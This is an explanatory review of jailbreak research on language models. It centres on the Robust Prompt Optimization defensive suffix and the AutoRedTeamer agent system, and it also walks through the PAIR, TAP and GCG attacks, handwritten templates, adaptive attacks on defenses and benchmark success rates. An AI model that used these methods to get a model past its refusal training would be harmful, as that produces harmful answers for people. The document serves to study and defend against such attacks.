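# Robust Prompt Optimization and AutoRedTeamer: Bo Li and Andy Zhou's work on jailbreak defense and automated red teaming

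## Jailbreaks, early defenses and how they were tested, 2023 to early 2024

A jailbreak is a change to a prompt that gets a language model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. Andy Zhou, Bo Li and Haohan Wang presented a defense against jailbreaks, Robust Prompt Optimization (RPO), at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2024. RPO computes a short string that a model's operator adds to every prompt. At NeurIPS in 2025, Zhou, Li and eight other researchers presented AutoRedTeamer, a system of AI agents for red teaming, which means attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses.

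*Robust Prompt Optimization for Defending Language Models Against Jailbreaking Attacks* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2024) lists all three authors at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, and Zhou also at Lapis Labs. *AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) lists Zhou still at Illinois and Li at the University of Chicago and the company Virtue AI, where part of the work took place during an internship. The other authors came from Stanford, Chicago, Virtue AI and Meta. Wang was not an author of the second paper.

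Both papers build on a burst of work from 2023 and early 2024. That work mainly used Vicuna, Llama-2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which are long out of date, so the success rates measured on them are now useful for little beyond comparing methods.

### Why a model trained to refuse can still be jailbroken

Developers pretrain a chat model on a very large body of text, train it to follow instructions, and then train it to refuse harmful requests. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two ways the refusal training can fail.

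They called one failure mode competing objectives. Training rewards a model both for obeying harmless instructions and for refusing harmful requests, and an attacker can word a prompt so that these goals conflict. For instance, the attacker might add a harmless-looking instruction to begin the answer with words that a refusal would be very unlikely to follow. The other failure mode, mismatched generalization, occurs because pretraining is broader than refusal training. GPT-4 had learned Base64, an encoding that turns text into strings of letters and digits, and could follow encoded requests, but its refusal training had probably never included one.

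Attacks built on these two ideas worked on over 96% of the requests the team tried on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, including all 32 in a set drawn from the two developers' own red teaming. When the team replaced the opening that the prompt demanded with a neutral greeting, GPT-4 stopped giving the harmful answers. This is decent evidence that the wording of the opening caused the failures, though the test did not examine the training itself. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the reasons for such failures as insufficiently understood, while *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) relies on the same two explanations. Wei and colleagues also argued that larger models would not solve the problem by themselves, because scale leaves the conflict between objectives in place and may widen the gap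 between what a model can do and what its safety training covers.

### Three kinds of attack

The oldest jailbreaks are handwritten templates, which people began sharing on social media soon after ChatGPT appeared. A template is a block of text that wraps around any request, such as a role for the model to play or rules against using the usual refusal phrases. Writing a template takes ingenuity, and developers can easily recognize one because its text is fixed.

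Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, handed the writing to another language model. Their method, Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), runs in a loop:

1. An attacker model writes a candidate prompt for a given harmful request.
2. The target model answers it.
3. A judge model decides whether the answer counts as harmful.
4. If it does not, the prompt, the answer and the verdict go back to the attacker model, which tries again.

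PAIR gives the attacker model the whole conversation history but sends the target only the current prompt. In the standard setting, it runs 30 of these conversations in parallel, each up to three rounds long, so it sends at most 90 queries per request. It needs access only to the target's answers (black-box access). It jailbroke Vicuna, an open model with little safety training, on 88% of requests and GPT-4 on 48%, but Llama-2 on only 4% and Claude 2 on none.

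PAIR follows each conversation as a single chain. *Tree of Attacks* (Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues, 2023) introduced TAP, a method that adds branching and pruning. At each step, the attacker model writes several variations of a prompt, an evaluator model prunes the unpromising ones before they reach the target, and the attacker then writes variations of the best remaining prompts. On GPT-4, TAP succeeded for 90% of requests with about 29 queries each, compared with 60% and about 38 queries for the best earlier method. Pruning mainly reduces the number of queries. Branching accounts for most of the gain in success; without it, the success rate on GPT-4 Turbo fell from 84% to 48%.

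Gradient search works quite differently. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, left the harmful request as it stood and searched for a suffix, a string of tokens (words or fragments of words) to place after it. Their Greedy Coordinate Gradient attack, GCG, looks for the suffix that makes an agreeable opening as likely as possible. In symbols it minimizes

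$$L(x) = -\log p(y^{*} \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the prompt with its suffix and $y^{*}$ is the opening of a compliant answer. A model that has begun to comply usually carries on. In each round the attack uses the model's gradients to list promising replacements for every token in the suffix, tests a random batch of single replacements, and keeps the best one. With 500 rounds of 512 candidates, one suffix costs about 256,000 model evaluations.

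GCG needs white-box access to a model's internals, but its suffixes sometimes also work on closed models. Zou and colleagues reported transfer success of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but only 2.1% on Claude. Chao and colleagues tested suffixes generated on Vicuna against a later version of GPT-4 and got 4%.

### Counting successes

All these percentages are attack success rates (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer, as decided by a judge model. For $N$ requests,

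$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \text{JUDGE}(\text{LLM}(p'_i))$$

where $p'_i$ is the $i$-th request after the attack has modified it, and the judge returns 1 for a harmful answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose a tester wraps 50 harmful requests in one template and sends them to a defended model. If the judge marks two of the answers as harmful, the ASR is 2/50, or 4%.

The choice of judge can change the measured ASR substantially. Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority vote of three human experts on 100 prompts and answers. GPT-4 agreed with the experts 88% of the time. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, agreed 76% of the time; it wrongly flagged 7% of harmless answers and missed 47% of harmful ones. Chao and colleagues still chose Llama Guard because it rarely raised false alarms and anyone could rerun it. With those error rates, an attack that succeeded half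 the time would show an ASR of about 30%. Zhou, Li and Wang also used Llama Guard for their results on JailbreakBench. ASRs are therefore comparable only when they come from the same judge, requests and model version.

Two test sets from 2024 were meant to fix these choices. Mantas Mazeika, Bo Li and ten co-authors published *HarmBench* (2024), with initial results for 18 attack methods on 33 models. It has 400 text requests, called behaviors. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) describes HarmBench's categories as standard requests, copyright violations, "contextual" requests embedded in a realistic situation, and multimodal requests. HarmBench also includes its own trained judge.

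JailbreakBench is smaller, with 100 behaviors split evenly across ten categories. Robey (2024) devotes a chapter of the dissertation *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* to the benchmark and notes that its categories were chosen with reference to OpenAI's usage policies. The results in that chapter use yet another judge, Llama-3-70B. Each behavior accounts for one percentage point of the ASR, so small differences between defenses mean little.

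### The first defenses

GCG suffixes look like gibberish, so the simplest defense is a perplexity filter. It uses a language model to measure how improbable a prompt's text is, and blocks the prompt if the average improbability per token passes a threshold. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, found that the filter caught practically every GCG prompt. It also blocked about 6% of ordinary instructions on average, or 9% in a version that checks the text in short windows. Its larger weakness is that it misses jailbreaks written by PAIR or by people, because they are in readable English.

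*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) relies on the fragility of GCG's adversarial suffixes. It makes several copies of the prompt, randomly changes a small percentage of the characters in each, runs the model on all of them, and takes a majority vote on whether the answers are harmful. It then returns one of the answers from the majority. Changing a tenth of the characters was enough to reduce GCG's attack success rate to below 1%.

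SmoothLLM requires one model call per copy of the prompt, and it loses some quality because the model reads damaged text. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama-2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. SmoothLLM has a mathematical guarantee, which assumes that a suffix always fails once some fixed number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) covers a probabilistic version. Readable attacks survive typos much better than suffixes do, and *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) rates SmoothLLM's protection against PAIR, one such attack, as only moderate.

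In the rephrasing defense, a second language model rewrites the prompt before it reaches the target model, and the rewrite tends to drop the suffix. Jain and colleagues found that rephrasing cut GCG's success rate on Vicuna from 79% to 5%, the same rate as with no attack. It helped little on Alpaca, which already answered 95% of harmful requests without an attack. Rephrasing also made answers to ordinary prompts worse, by roughly 10 to 15% on a standard quality test.

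The last of the early defenses, from Wei, Wang and colleagues' *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023), puts one or two examples of refused requests in front of the user's prompt for the model to imitate. The examples added at most 2% to the running time.

Zhou, Li and Wang later ran all four defenses on JailbreakBench. Their attack success rates for Vicuna were:

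| Defense | GCG | PAIR | Handwritten templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 82% | 79% |
| Perplexity filter | 1% | 81% | 79% |
| SmoothLLM | 1% | 47% | 64% |
| Rephrasing | 4% | 25% | 15% |
| Few-shot refusals | 1% | 27% | 41% |

Every defense nearly stops GCG, the attack most of them were designed against, but the readable attacks succeed at very different rates. The figures come from a team with a rival defense, although it used the benchmark's own versions of the first three defenses at default settings. The few-shot row seems to overstate how well that defense works. Zeming Wei's team tested a smaller Vicuna model on different requests and found that two examples lowered PAIR's success rate only from 59% to 48%.

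### Fixed attacks and attackers who adjust

A static attack uses the same prompt or template against every model and defense. An adaptive attack is one the attacker adjusts to the particular defense. The 4% in the example with 50 requests is a result for a static attack, so it is a poor guide to how often someone who keeps trying would succeed. If each new wording had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker with PAIR's 90 queries would get through at least once with probability $1 - 0.96^{90}$, about 97%. Real attempts are not independent, so the true probability could be lower or higher. A model that refuses one wording is more likely to refuse the next, but the attacker can also learn from each refusal.

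The few-shot defense, with two refusal examples in the prompt, cut the success rate of GCG suffixes computed on other models from 60% to 4% against Vicuna. Wei, Wang and colleagues then ran GCG on Vicuna itself with the refusal examples in place, and it succeeded 75% of the time, down from 95% without the defense. The defense therefore removed 93% of the successes in the transfer test but only 21% in the adaptive one. Part of that gap comes from the second attacker's access to Vicuna's gradients rather than from adapting to the defense. Still, an operator who had seen only the 4% figure would have badly underestimated the risk.

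Adaptive attacks did not always defeat the defenses. Jain and colleagues gave GCG the extra goal of producing fluent text, but the search could not satisfy both goals. A similar attack in the RPO paper did somewhat better, raising GCG's success against the perplexity filter on Vicuna from 1% to 14%. Robey and colleagues, who call adaptive attacks the gold standard for evaluation, found theirs no stronger against SmoothLLM than ordinary GCG. But they had to optimize it on a stand-in for the defense, because SmoothLLM's random changes and vote have no usable gradient. These failures may be due as much to the limits of 2023's text optimizers as to the strength of the defenses. Harder adaptive tests of published defenses followed in 2025.

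### Adversarial training

Computer vision had been through a similar contest. Researchers there had found that tiny changes to an image, invisible to people, could make a classifier mislabel it. The defense that held up best was adversarial training, which trains the model on the worst inputs an attacker could produce:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big]$$

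Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, and $f_\theta$ the classifier with weights $\theta$. The inner part searches for the change $\delta$, no larger than $\epsilon$, that causes the greatest error $L$. The outer part adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Training alternates between the two, so the attack is updated as the weights change.

Adversarial training is slow, lowers accuracy on clean images and protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. Zou and colleagues observed that practitioners almost never use such defenses. The method requires far more computation for language models. An image classifier can be attacked with one to five gradient computations, whereas Jain and colleagues estimated that GCG takes five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks in vision. They tried a less computationally demanding substitute, mixing human-written attack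 prompts into a model's training, but GCG still succeeded about 95% of the time. *HarmBench* soon introduced a more efficient form of adversarial training that improved resistance to GCG but still required retraining the model. RPO uses the same nested optimization as adversarial training but adjusts part of the prompt instead of the model's weights.

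## Robust Prompt Optimization, 2024

RPO is a prompt-level defense, meaning it changes only the text given to the model. The operator adds the same 20-token defensive suffix after every user's text. Zhou and colleagues found this suffix with the same kind of gradient search that GCG uses to find harmful ones. During the search, they kept regenerating attacks against the current suffix so that the final suffix would not depend on any single fixed attack.

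### The objective

The method uses two losses. Let $x_j$ be a harmful request, $A$ an attack that rewrites it, and $s$ the defensive suffix. The adversarial loss is GCG's loss with the suffix in place, and is low when the model is likely to begin a compliant answer. The safe loss has the same form but is low when the model is likely to begin a refusal:

$$L^{\text{adv}}(A(x_j), s) = -\log p(y_j^{\text{comply}} \mid A(x_j), s)$$

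$$L^{\text{safe}}(A(x_j), s) = -\log p(y_j^{\text{refuse}} \mid A(x_j), s)$$

For each request, the attacker picks the prompt change with the lowest adversarial loss from a set of attacks $\mathcal{A}$. The defender then picks the suffix with the lowest total safe loss on the changed prompts:

$$A_j^{*} = \arg\min_{A \in \mathcal{A}} L^{\text{adv}}(A(x_j), s)$$

$$s^{*} = \arg\min_{s} \sum_{j} L^{\text{safe}}(A_j^{*}(x_j), s)$$

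Suppose three attacks give the compliant opening probabilities of 0.1%, 0.5% and 2% with the current suffix. The attacker picks the one with 2%. If a new suffix then raises the probability of a refusal on that prompt from 60% to 75%, the safe loss falls from 0.51 to 0.29.

In RPO, the attacker and defender each minimize their own loss, whereas in adversarial training the attacker maximizes the same loss that the defender minimizes. The attack that makes compliance most likely in RPO is therefore not necessarily the one that makes refusal least likely. Both losses also depend only on the opening of the answer, which does not always determine the rest. The "worst case" is only the worst of the attacks in $\mathcal{A}$. Zhou and colleagues used three: GCG, PAIR and handwritten jailbreaks from a website where people shared them.

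### The search

The team ran the search on Llama-2-7B. For requests, they drew 25 at random from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions that Zou and colleagues had released with GCG. The search took 500 steps:

1. Add the current suffix to each of the 25 requests.
2. Every 50 steps, attack again with the suffix in place. GCG and PAIR generate new prompts until one breaks the suffix or the compute budget runs out, while the handwritten jailbreaks stay the same. For each request, keep the attack with the lowest adversarial loss.
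3. For each of the 20 positions in the suffix, use the gradient of the safe loss to list the 256 replacement tokens most likely to lower it.
4. Draw 64 of these replacements at random and measure the actual safe loss of each resulting suffix over all the requests.
5. Keep the best one as the new suffix.

Step 4 is necessary because the gradient only estimates the effect of swapping one token for another. The lists in step 3 contain 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible replacements, and the search tests just over 1% of them at each step. Over 500 steps, it tests 32,000 candidate suffixes on 25 requests each, which takes about 800,000 model evaluations. Generating attacks also takes a lot of compute, so the team did it only once every 50 steps. The whole search ran on a single data-center GPU.

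An operator can reuse the finished suffix on other models. The paper's results for Vicuna, Qwen, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 all use the suffix computed on Llama-2-7B, so the defense does not require access to the internals of the model it protects.

### The theorems

The paper's theoretical analysis defines a suffix's benefit, Diff, as the attack success rate without the suffix minus the rate with it. Proposition 3.1 states that Diff is at least zero for the requests and attacker used in the search. This would hold if the search always found the best possible suffix, but a greedy search that tests 1% of the replacements at each step is not guaranteed to find it. Even if the proposition holds, it does not guarantee that the suffix reduces attack success, because Diff could be zero.

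Lemma 3.2 is about new requests of the same kind. It bounds the chance that the benefit measured on $n$ requests exceeds the true average benefit by $\epsilon$ or more:

$$P(\text{measured} - \text{true} \ge \epsilon) \le e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

With $n = 25$, the right-hand side equals 5% when $\epsilon$ is about 0.24, so at 95% confidence the true benefit could be about 24 percentage points lower than the measured one.

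Even that figure applies only to a suffix chosen before anyone drew the 25 requests, whereas RPO chooses its suffix for doing well on exactly those requests. The standard correction makes the bound hold for every suffix the search could have returned. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows $32{,}000^{20}$ suffixes, and $\epsilon$ becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{20 \ln 32{,}000 + \ln 20}{2 \times 25}} \approx 2.05$$

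A success rate cannot change by more than 1, so the corrected bound rules nothing out. Getting the bound back down to 0.24 would take more than 1,700 requests. The correction is crude, and the suffix may well have overfitted much less than the corrected bound allows, but the lemma cannot prove that.

Proposition 3.3 deals with an unknown attacker, and here the definition itself is wrong. As printed, it subtracts the *training* attacker's success rate with the suffix from the unknown attacker's success rate without it. Suppose the training attack succeeds on 40% of requests without the suffix and 10% with it, while a stronger, unknown attack succeeds on 80% without it and 75% with it. The real benefit against the stronger attack is 5 points. The printed definition gives 80 − 10 = 70 points because it uses the training attack's 10% instead of the unknown attack's 75%.

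The proposition then adds a term that grows as the unknown attacker gets stronger, so the guaranteed benefit rises even though, according to the surrounding text, protection may degrade. The proposition also fails for weak attackers. If the unknown attack succeeds on only 5% of requests without the suffix, the benefit by definition is 5 − 10 = −5 points, but the proposition guarantees at least the 30 points measured against the training attack.

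Theorem 3.4 combines new requests with an unknown attacker and inherits the problem. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it promises

$$\text{Diff}_{\text{unknown}} \ge \text{Diff}_{\text{training}} - \sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{1}{\delta}} + n\,p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the unknown attacker is stronger on a given request. For 25 requests and $p = 0.5$, the last term is 12.5, a guaranteed improvement of 1,250 percentage points. The theorem therefore does not show that RPO protects against attacks left out of the search. The explanation in the text, that a suffix built against strong attacks should hold against weaker ones and may fail against stronger ones, is reasonable, but only experiments can support it.

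### Results for attacks used in the search

On JailbreakBench, Zhou and colleagues tested the three attacks that they had also used to compute the suffix. The requests came from a different set. PAIR was the most informative of the three because it still worked on several of the undefended models. Its success rates were:

| Model | No defense | Best other defense | RPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 82% | 25% (rephrasing) | 16% |
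| GPT-3.5 | 76% | 8% (few-shot refusals) | 6% |
| Qwen | 68% | 13% (rephrasing) | 4% |
| GPT-4 | 50% | 10% (few-shot refusals) | 6% |
| Llama-2-7B | 4% | 1% (SmoothLLM) | 0% |
| Llama-2-13B | 2% | 1% (SmoothLLM and few-shot refusals) | 1% |

The large reductions on Vicuna, Qwen and the GPT models show that a suffix computed on one model can work on others. RPO's lead over the other defenses is less certain. The paper emphasizes a 19-point advantage over SmoothLLM on GPT-4, but few-shot refusals came within four requests of RPO. The team ran no repeats and gave no error bars, citing the cost of evaluation.

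With RPO, GCG's success rate fell to 0% on all six models. That was at most a small improvement over the perplexity filter and few-shot refusals, which also held GCG to 1% or less on every model. With no defense, GCG had succeeded on at most 2% of requests on GPT-4 and the two Llama-2 models. The paper describes Llama-2-7B with RPO as the first model to be fully robust on JailbreakBench. RPO achieved this by stopping the four PAIR attacks and two GCG attacks that had succeeded on the undefended model.

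RPO did much worse against the handwritten jailbreaks. It lowered their success rate on Vicuna only from 79% to 70%, while rephrasing lowered it to 15% and few-shot refusals to 41%. On Qwen, RPO lowered the rate from 58% to 45%, one point less than SmoothLLM did. This is surprising because RPO's search had included handwritten jailbreaks, and their text does not change.

Zhou and colleagues suggest that Vicuna's lack of safety training made it less responsive to the suffix. That cannot fully explain the result, because the few-shot defense also relies on the model's own tendency to refuse and worked considerably better. Using Llama-2-7B for the search may also have mattered. Handwritten jailbreaks never succeeded on that model, so the selection step probably seldom picked them over GCG and PAIR, leaving few steps to optimize the suffix against them.

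### Results for new attacks

HarmBench was a harder test, because it includes kinds of request that were missing from the search, such as requests for copyrighted text. Zhou and colleagues used the six text attacks with the highest average success rates. GCG and PAIR had been part of the search, but four others had not:

- TAP, the branching version of PAIR.
- AutoDAN, which evolves handwritten jailbreaks with a genetic algorithm.
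- A few-shot attack, in which a language model writes new test prompts from earlier examples.
- Persuasive Adversarial Prompts (PAP), which rewrite a request using persuasion strategies.

Splitting the results by whether an attack was in the search gives these average success rates, in percent, without and with RPO:

| Model | All six attacks | GCG and PAIR | Four new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-13B | 48.0 → 29.6 | 58.0 → 25.1 | 43.0 → 31.9 |
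| Llama-2-7B | 9.7 → 3.2 | 20.7 → 5.9 | 4.2 → 2.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 27.2 → 18.5 | 39.5 → 19.4 | 21.1 → 18.0 |
| GPT-4 | 19.2 → 15.7 | 28.1 → 20.1 | 14.8 → 13.5 |

RPO never raised the success rate of any attack. On Vicuna, it noticeably reduced the success rates of some new attacks, from 32.2% to 13.0% for the few-shot attack and from 53.6% to 37.2% for TAP. The rate for AutoDAN, which starts from handwritten jailbreaks, fell only from 65.9% to 59.5%. On GPT-4, the average improvement against new attacks was little more than one percentage point. On each GPT model, nearly two thirds of RPO's total improvement was against GCG, which a perplexity filter already stops.

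The results for PAIR on GPT-4 are the hardest to reconcile. RPO cut PAIR's success rate from 50% to 6% on JailbreakBench, but only from 33.8% to 31.2% on HarmBench with the same suffix. The paper attributes the weaker HarmBench results to unfamiliar attacks and requests, but PAIR was a familiar attack. The requests, the particular PAIR prompts and the judge remain possible causes, and the paper does not separate them. Both results are for static attacks, since the team used the jailbreak prompts supplied with each benchmark.

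### The paper's own adaptive test

Zhou and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the suffix and can optimize against it. On Vicuna, PAIR's success rate rose from 16% to 20% and GCG's from 0% to 1%. On Llama-2, both stayed at 0%. PAIR sometimes got a response that began as if complying, but the rest was harmless or irrelevant.

These results are encouraging, but the test was mild. GCG and PAIR had only their standard budgets, and the team did not include the GPT models. The Llama-2 result is especially weak evidence because GCG succeeded on just 2% of the JailbreakBench requests even without a defense. On HarmBench, GCG succeeded on 31.9% of requests against undefended Llama-2 and on 6.7% with RPO, but it did not adapt to the suffix.

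### Costs

The suffix adds 20 tokens to each prompt, which requires far less compute than SmoothLLM's extra model calls. To check for side effects, Zhou and colleagues used MT-Bench, which scores the quality of multi-turn conversations out of 10, and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The MT-Bench score fell from 6.57 to 5.96 on Vicuna, from 8.32 to 7.81 on GPT-3.5, from 6.18 to 6.05 on Llama-2 and from 9.32 to 9.20 on GPT-4. MMLU accuracy dropped by at most two percentage points.

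The team found that RPO did not cause unnecessary refusals, even though the search had used only harmful requests. They suggest that the suffix strengthens an existing tendency to refuse harmful requests rather than creating a new one. As a side effect, models sometimes commented on the suffix. When asked why cats rub against people's legs, one model first pointed out a possible typing error at the end of the message, then answered normally.

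This happened mainly with short prompts, so Zhou and colleagues recommend adding the suffix only to longer ones, reasoning that strong attacks make prompts longer. An attacker who learned of this rule could try to keep prompts short enough to avoid the suffix. The paper does not test this length-based version of the defense against attacks.

### From workshop paper to NeurIPS

Zhou and colleagues released the first preprint in January 2024 and gave a talk on the work at an ICLR workshop on language model security that year. The workshop version's abstract reported that RPO cut attack success on Starling-7B, an open model, from 84% to 8.66% across 20 jailbreaks, and cut the strongest attack's success rate on GPT-4 from 92% to 6%. The abstract also described RPO as the first adversarial objective for defending language models against jailbreaks.

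By the final version of November 2024, the team had replaced these tests with JailbreakBench and HarmBench. The final abstract again reports 6% for GPT-4, but this is now PAIR's success rate on JailbreakBench, down from 50% without the defense. Because the tests differ, the second 6% does not replicate the first. The final abstract also drops the claim to be first and calls the results state of the art. It omits the HarmBench averages, although the paper acknowledges that RPO does not usually make a model fully robust.

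### Prompt Adversarial Tuning

Mo, Wang and colleagues (2024) arrived at nearly the same idea in *Fight Back Against Jailbreaking via Prompt Adversarial Tuning*, released as a preprint in February 2024 and presented at the same NeurIPS conference as RPO. Their method, PAT, computes a 15-token string that the operator puts before the user's prompt. Like RPO, it uses GCG's search and 25 requests from AdvBench, but it differs in two important ways.

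PAT trains against one kind of attack. It alternates between updating a single 20-token attack string, shared by all the requests, and updating the defensive string. RPO instead chooses among three attacks for each request. PAT also includes ordinary questions in the defender's loss:

$$\alpha\, L^{\text{benign}} + (1-\alpha)\, L^{\text{safe}}$$

Here $L^{\text{benign}}$ is low when the model is likely to give the expected answer to a harmless question from a set of 100 real search queries. A larger $\alpha$ preserves more of the model's usefulness but gives less protection.

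On Vicuna-7B, PAT cut the average success rate of five attacks from 70.8% to 1.8%. PAIR's success rate fell from 79% to 1%, although PAT had not trained on it. The MT-Bench score rose slightly, from 6.55 to 6.68, whereas RPO had lowered it on the larger Vicuna. PAT also trained on ordinary questions, which may explain the difference, but the advantage did not carry over consistently to other models. A PAT string computed on two Vicuna models lowered GPT-4's MT-Bench score from 9.32 to 8.77, a bigger loss than RPO's. The same string worked well against handwritten attacks on the GPT models, cutting the success rate of Base64-encoded requests on GPT-3.5 from 32% to 2%. Mo and colleagues did not report results for handwritten attacks on Vicuna, where RPO had struggled with them.

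They designed PAT for attackers who cannot see the defense, and argued that robustness against fully informed attackers is an ideal, not a practical goal. They still ran an adaptive test. These were the success rates on Vicuna-7B:

| Attack | No defense | PAT, static attack | PAT, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 92% | 1% | 23% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 5% | 37% |
| PAIR | 79% | 1% | 21% |
| TAP | 55% | 2% | 18% |

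PAT still stopped most of the attacks, but its near-zero attack success rates in static tests greatly understated the risk from an informed attacker. On Llama-2-7B, the same change raised GCG's success rate from 0% to 12% and PAIR's from 1% to 15%. RPO's adaptive test had shown increases of at most four percentage points. Since the two defenses are very similar, RPO's smaller increases could mean that training against several attacks made it more robust, or that its adaptive test was weaker. Neither team tested the other's defense, and they used different requests and sizes of Vicuna, so their papers don't establish which explanation is right.

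## AutoRedTeamer, 2025

By 2025, researchers were publishing jailbreaks faster than testers could turn them into working code. Most automated red teaming tools refined one kind of attack at a time, so they missed combinations that work better than single attacks, and they usually relied on people to supply the harmful requests. AutoRedTeamer, which Zhou and colleagues released as a preprint in March 2025, automates coding new attacks, combining them, and writing the harmful requests. One AI agent, the strategy proposer, reads new research and adds attacks to a library. A second, the red teaming agent, uses the library to test a model. The system needs only black-box access to the target.

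### Turning papers into attacks

The strategy proposer starts with four attacks that people designed. These are PAIR, a set of handwritten jailbreaks, a template by a jailbreaker known as Pliny the Prompter, and ArtPrompt, which hides sensitive words in pictures made of text characters. It then expands the library:

1. Search an academic database for jailbreak papers from the past year.
2. Score each paper for novelty, difference from the attacks already in the library, and reported success.
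3. Draft proposals from the best papers. Some adapt a published attack, while others combine ideas from several papers.
4. Write each proposal as a Python program.
5. Try the program on a small set of HarmBench requests, and revise it if its ASR is below 30%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the code, and the open model Mixtral-8x22B handled the other tasks. The pseudocode in the appendix is stricter than this description because it has no revision step and leaves out any attack that does not exceed 30%.

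Zhou and colleagues count eight new attacks in the main text but list 13 in the appendix. Most rewrite a request in a different style, such as technical jargon, role play or an uncommon dialect. The team describes two as novel, one that relies on obscure cultural references and another that disguises the request as a puzzle. The cultural attack succeeded on 48% of requests to Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 40% for ArtPrompt and 63% for the Pliny template.

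The 30% threshold applies to each attack in isolation. An attack that breaks 35% of requests enters the library even if older attacks already break the same ones, while one that breaks 20% stays out even if no other attack works on those requests.

### The testing loop

The red teaming agent accepts either a specific request or the name of a risk category, such as "hate speech". The Risk Analyzer module breaks this input down into narrower harms and the settings where they might occur, and the Seed Prompt Generator uses these to write test cases. For each case, the Strategy Designer picks one attack and writes a justification. Its instructions are to favor attacks it has tried fewer than ten times.

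After the target answers, an Evaluator scores the harm from 1 to 10. A Relevance Checker looks for test cases that have become vague or drifted from the original category. The agent rewrites or replaces these, along with cases that keep failing, and starts another round.

Three memories guide the choice of attack:

- **Long-term memory** stores earlier test cases and the attacks used on them. The agent looks up similar cases by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text.
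- **Attack metrics memory** keeps each attack's success rate, cost and number of uses.
- **Short-term memory** records the attacks already applied to the current case.

The system also tracks how well sequences of attacks have worked. As a harmless example, suppose the forbidden category is film spoilers:

1. The Risk Analyzer lists plot twists, deaths and final scenes. The Seed Prompt Generator writes a test case that asks how a certain film ends.
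2. Long-term memory returns similar cases in which role play worked, and the metrics show that role play is cheap and succeeds 40% of the time. The Strategy Designer picks it.
3. The target gives only a vague hint, which the Evaluator scores as 3. The agent lowers role play's success rate and notes in short-term memory that it has tried it.
4. In the next round, the Strategy Designer adds a historical setting. The target reveals the ending, the Evaluator scores the answer as 9, and the agent saves the prompt and credits the combination.

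If the rewritten prompt had turned into a general question about film history, the Relevance Checker would have flagged it for replacement.

### Results on HarmBench

Zhou and colleagues tested AutoRedTeamer on 240 HarmBench requests against four target models, with GPT-4o as the judge. They turned off the Seed Prompt Generator so that every method started from the same requests. They compared AutoRedTeamer with PAIR, TAP, and two systems that do much of their work in advance. Rainbow Teaming searches for a varied collection of successful prompts instead of a single best one. AutoDAN-Turbo (Liu et al., 2025), which Bo Li also co-authored, discovers attack strategies through its own attempts and stores them for reuse.

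The table gives each method's ASR, followed in parentheses by the average number of model calls per request:

| Method | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o | Mixtral-8x7B | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Calls in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 60% (26) | 53% (27) | 81% (25) | 4% (25) | None |
| TAP | 60% (762) | 66% (683) | 88% (632) | 5% (723) | None |
| Rainbow Teaming | 18% (4) | 16% (4) | 71% (4) | 0% (4) | 6,000 |
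| AutoDAN-Turbo | 67% (8) | 76% (6) | 96% (3) | 2% (258) | 60,000 |
| AutoRedTeamer | 82% (14) | 69% (16) | 96% (9) | 28% (12) | 82 |

AutoDAN-Turbo had a higher attack success rate (ASR) than AutoRedTeamer on GPT-4o and the same rate on Mixtral, and it used fewer calls per request on every model except Claude, although the paper's caption says AutoRedTeamer has a higher ASR at a lower cost on all four models. AutoRedTeamer's big advantage is in preparation, because AutoDAN-Turbo needs 60,000 calls in advance. On Llama, AutoDAN-Turbo saved six calls per request, so it would take about 10,000 requests to make up for those calls.

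AutoRedTeamer's most impressive result is on Claude, where the other four methods barely worked. Zhou and colleagues call AutoRedTeamer the only method with nontrivial success there, but the Pliny template, which was in its library from the start, reached a 14% success rate by itself.

The 82 advance calls are surprisingly few. If they include validation, each of the eight new attacks had only about ten calls, too few to reliably tell an attack that works 30% of the time from one that works 15%.

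### The headline claims

The abstract reports "20% higher attack success rates" on Llama-3.1-70B and 46% less computation than existing approaches. The 46% figure matches the difference between AutoRedTeamer's 14 calls per request and PAIR's 26. The same comparison gives reductions of 41% on GPT-4o, 64% on Mixtral and 52% on Claude.

AutoRedTeamer ran more slowly than PAIR despite making fewer calls. The full test on Llama took 4 hours and 25 minutes, compared with 1 hour and 36 minutes for PAIR and 6 hours and 14 minutes for TAP. An operator who pays for hardware by the hour would therefore pay more to run AutoRedTeamer than PAIR.

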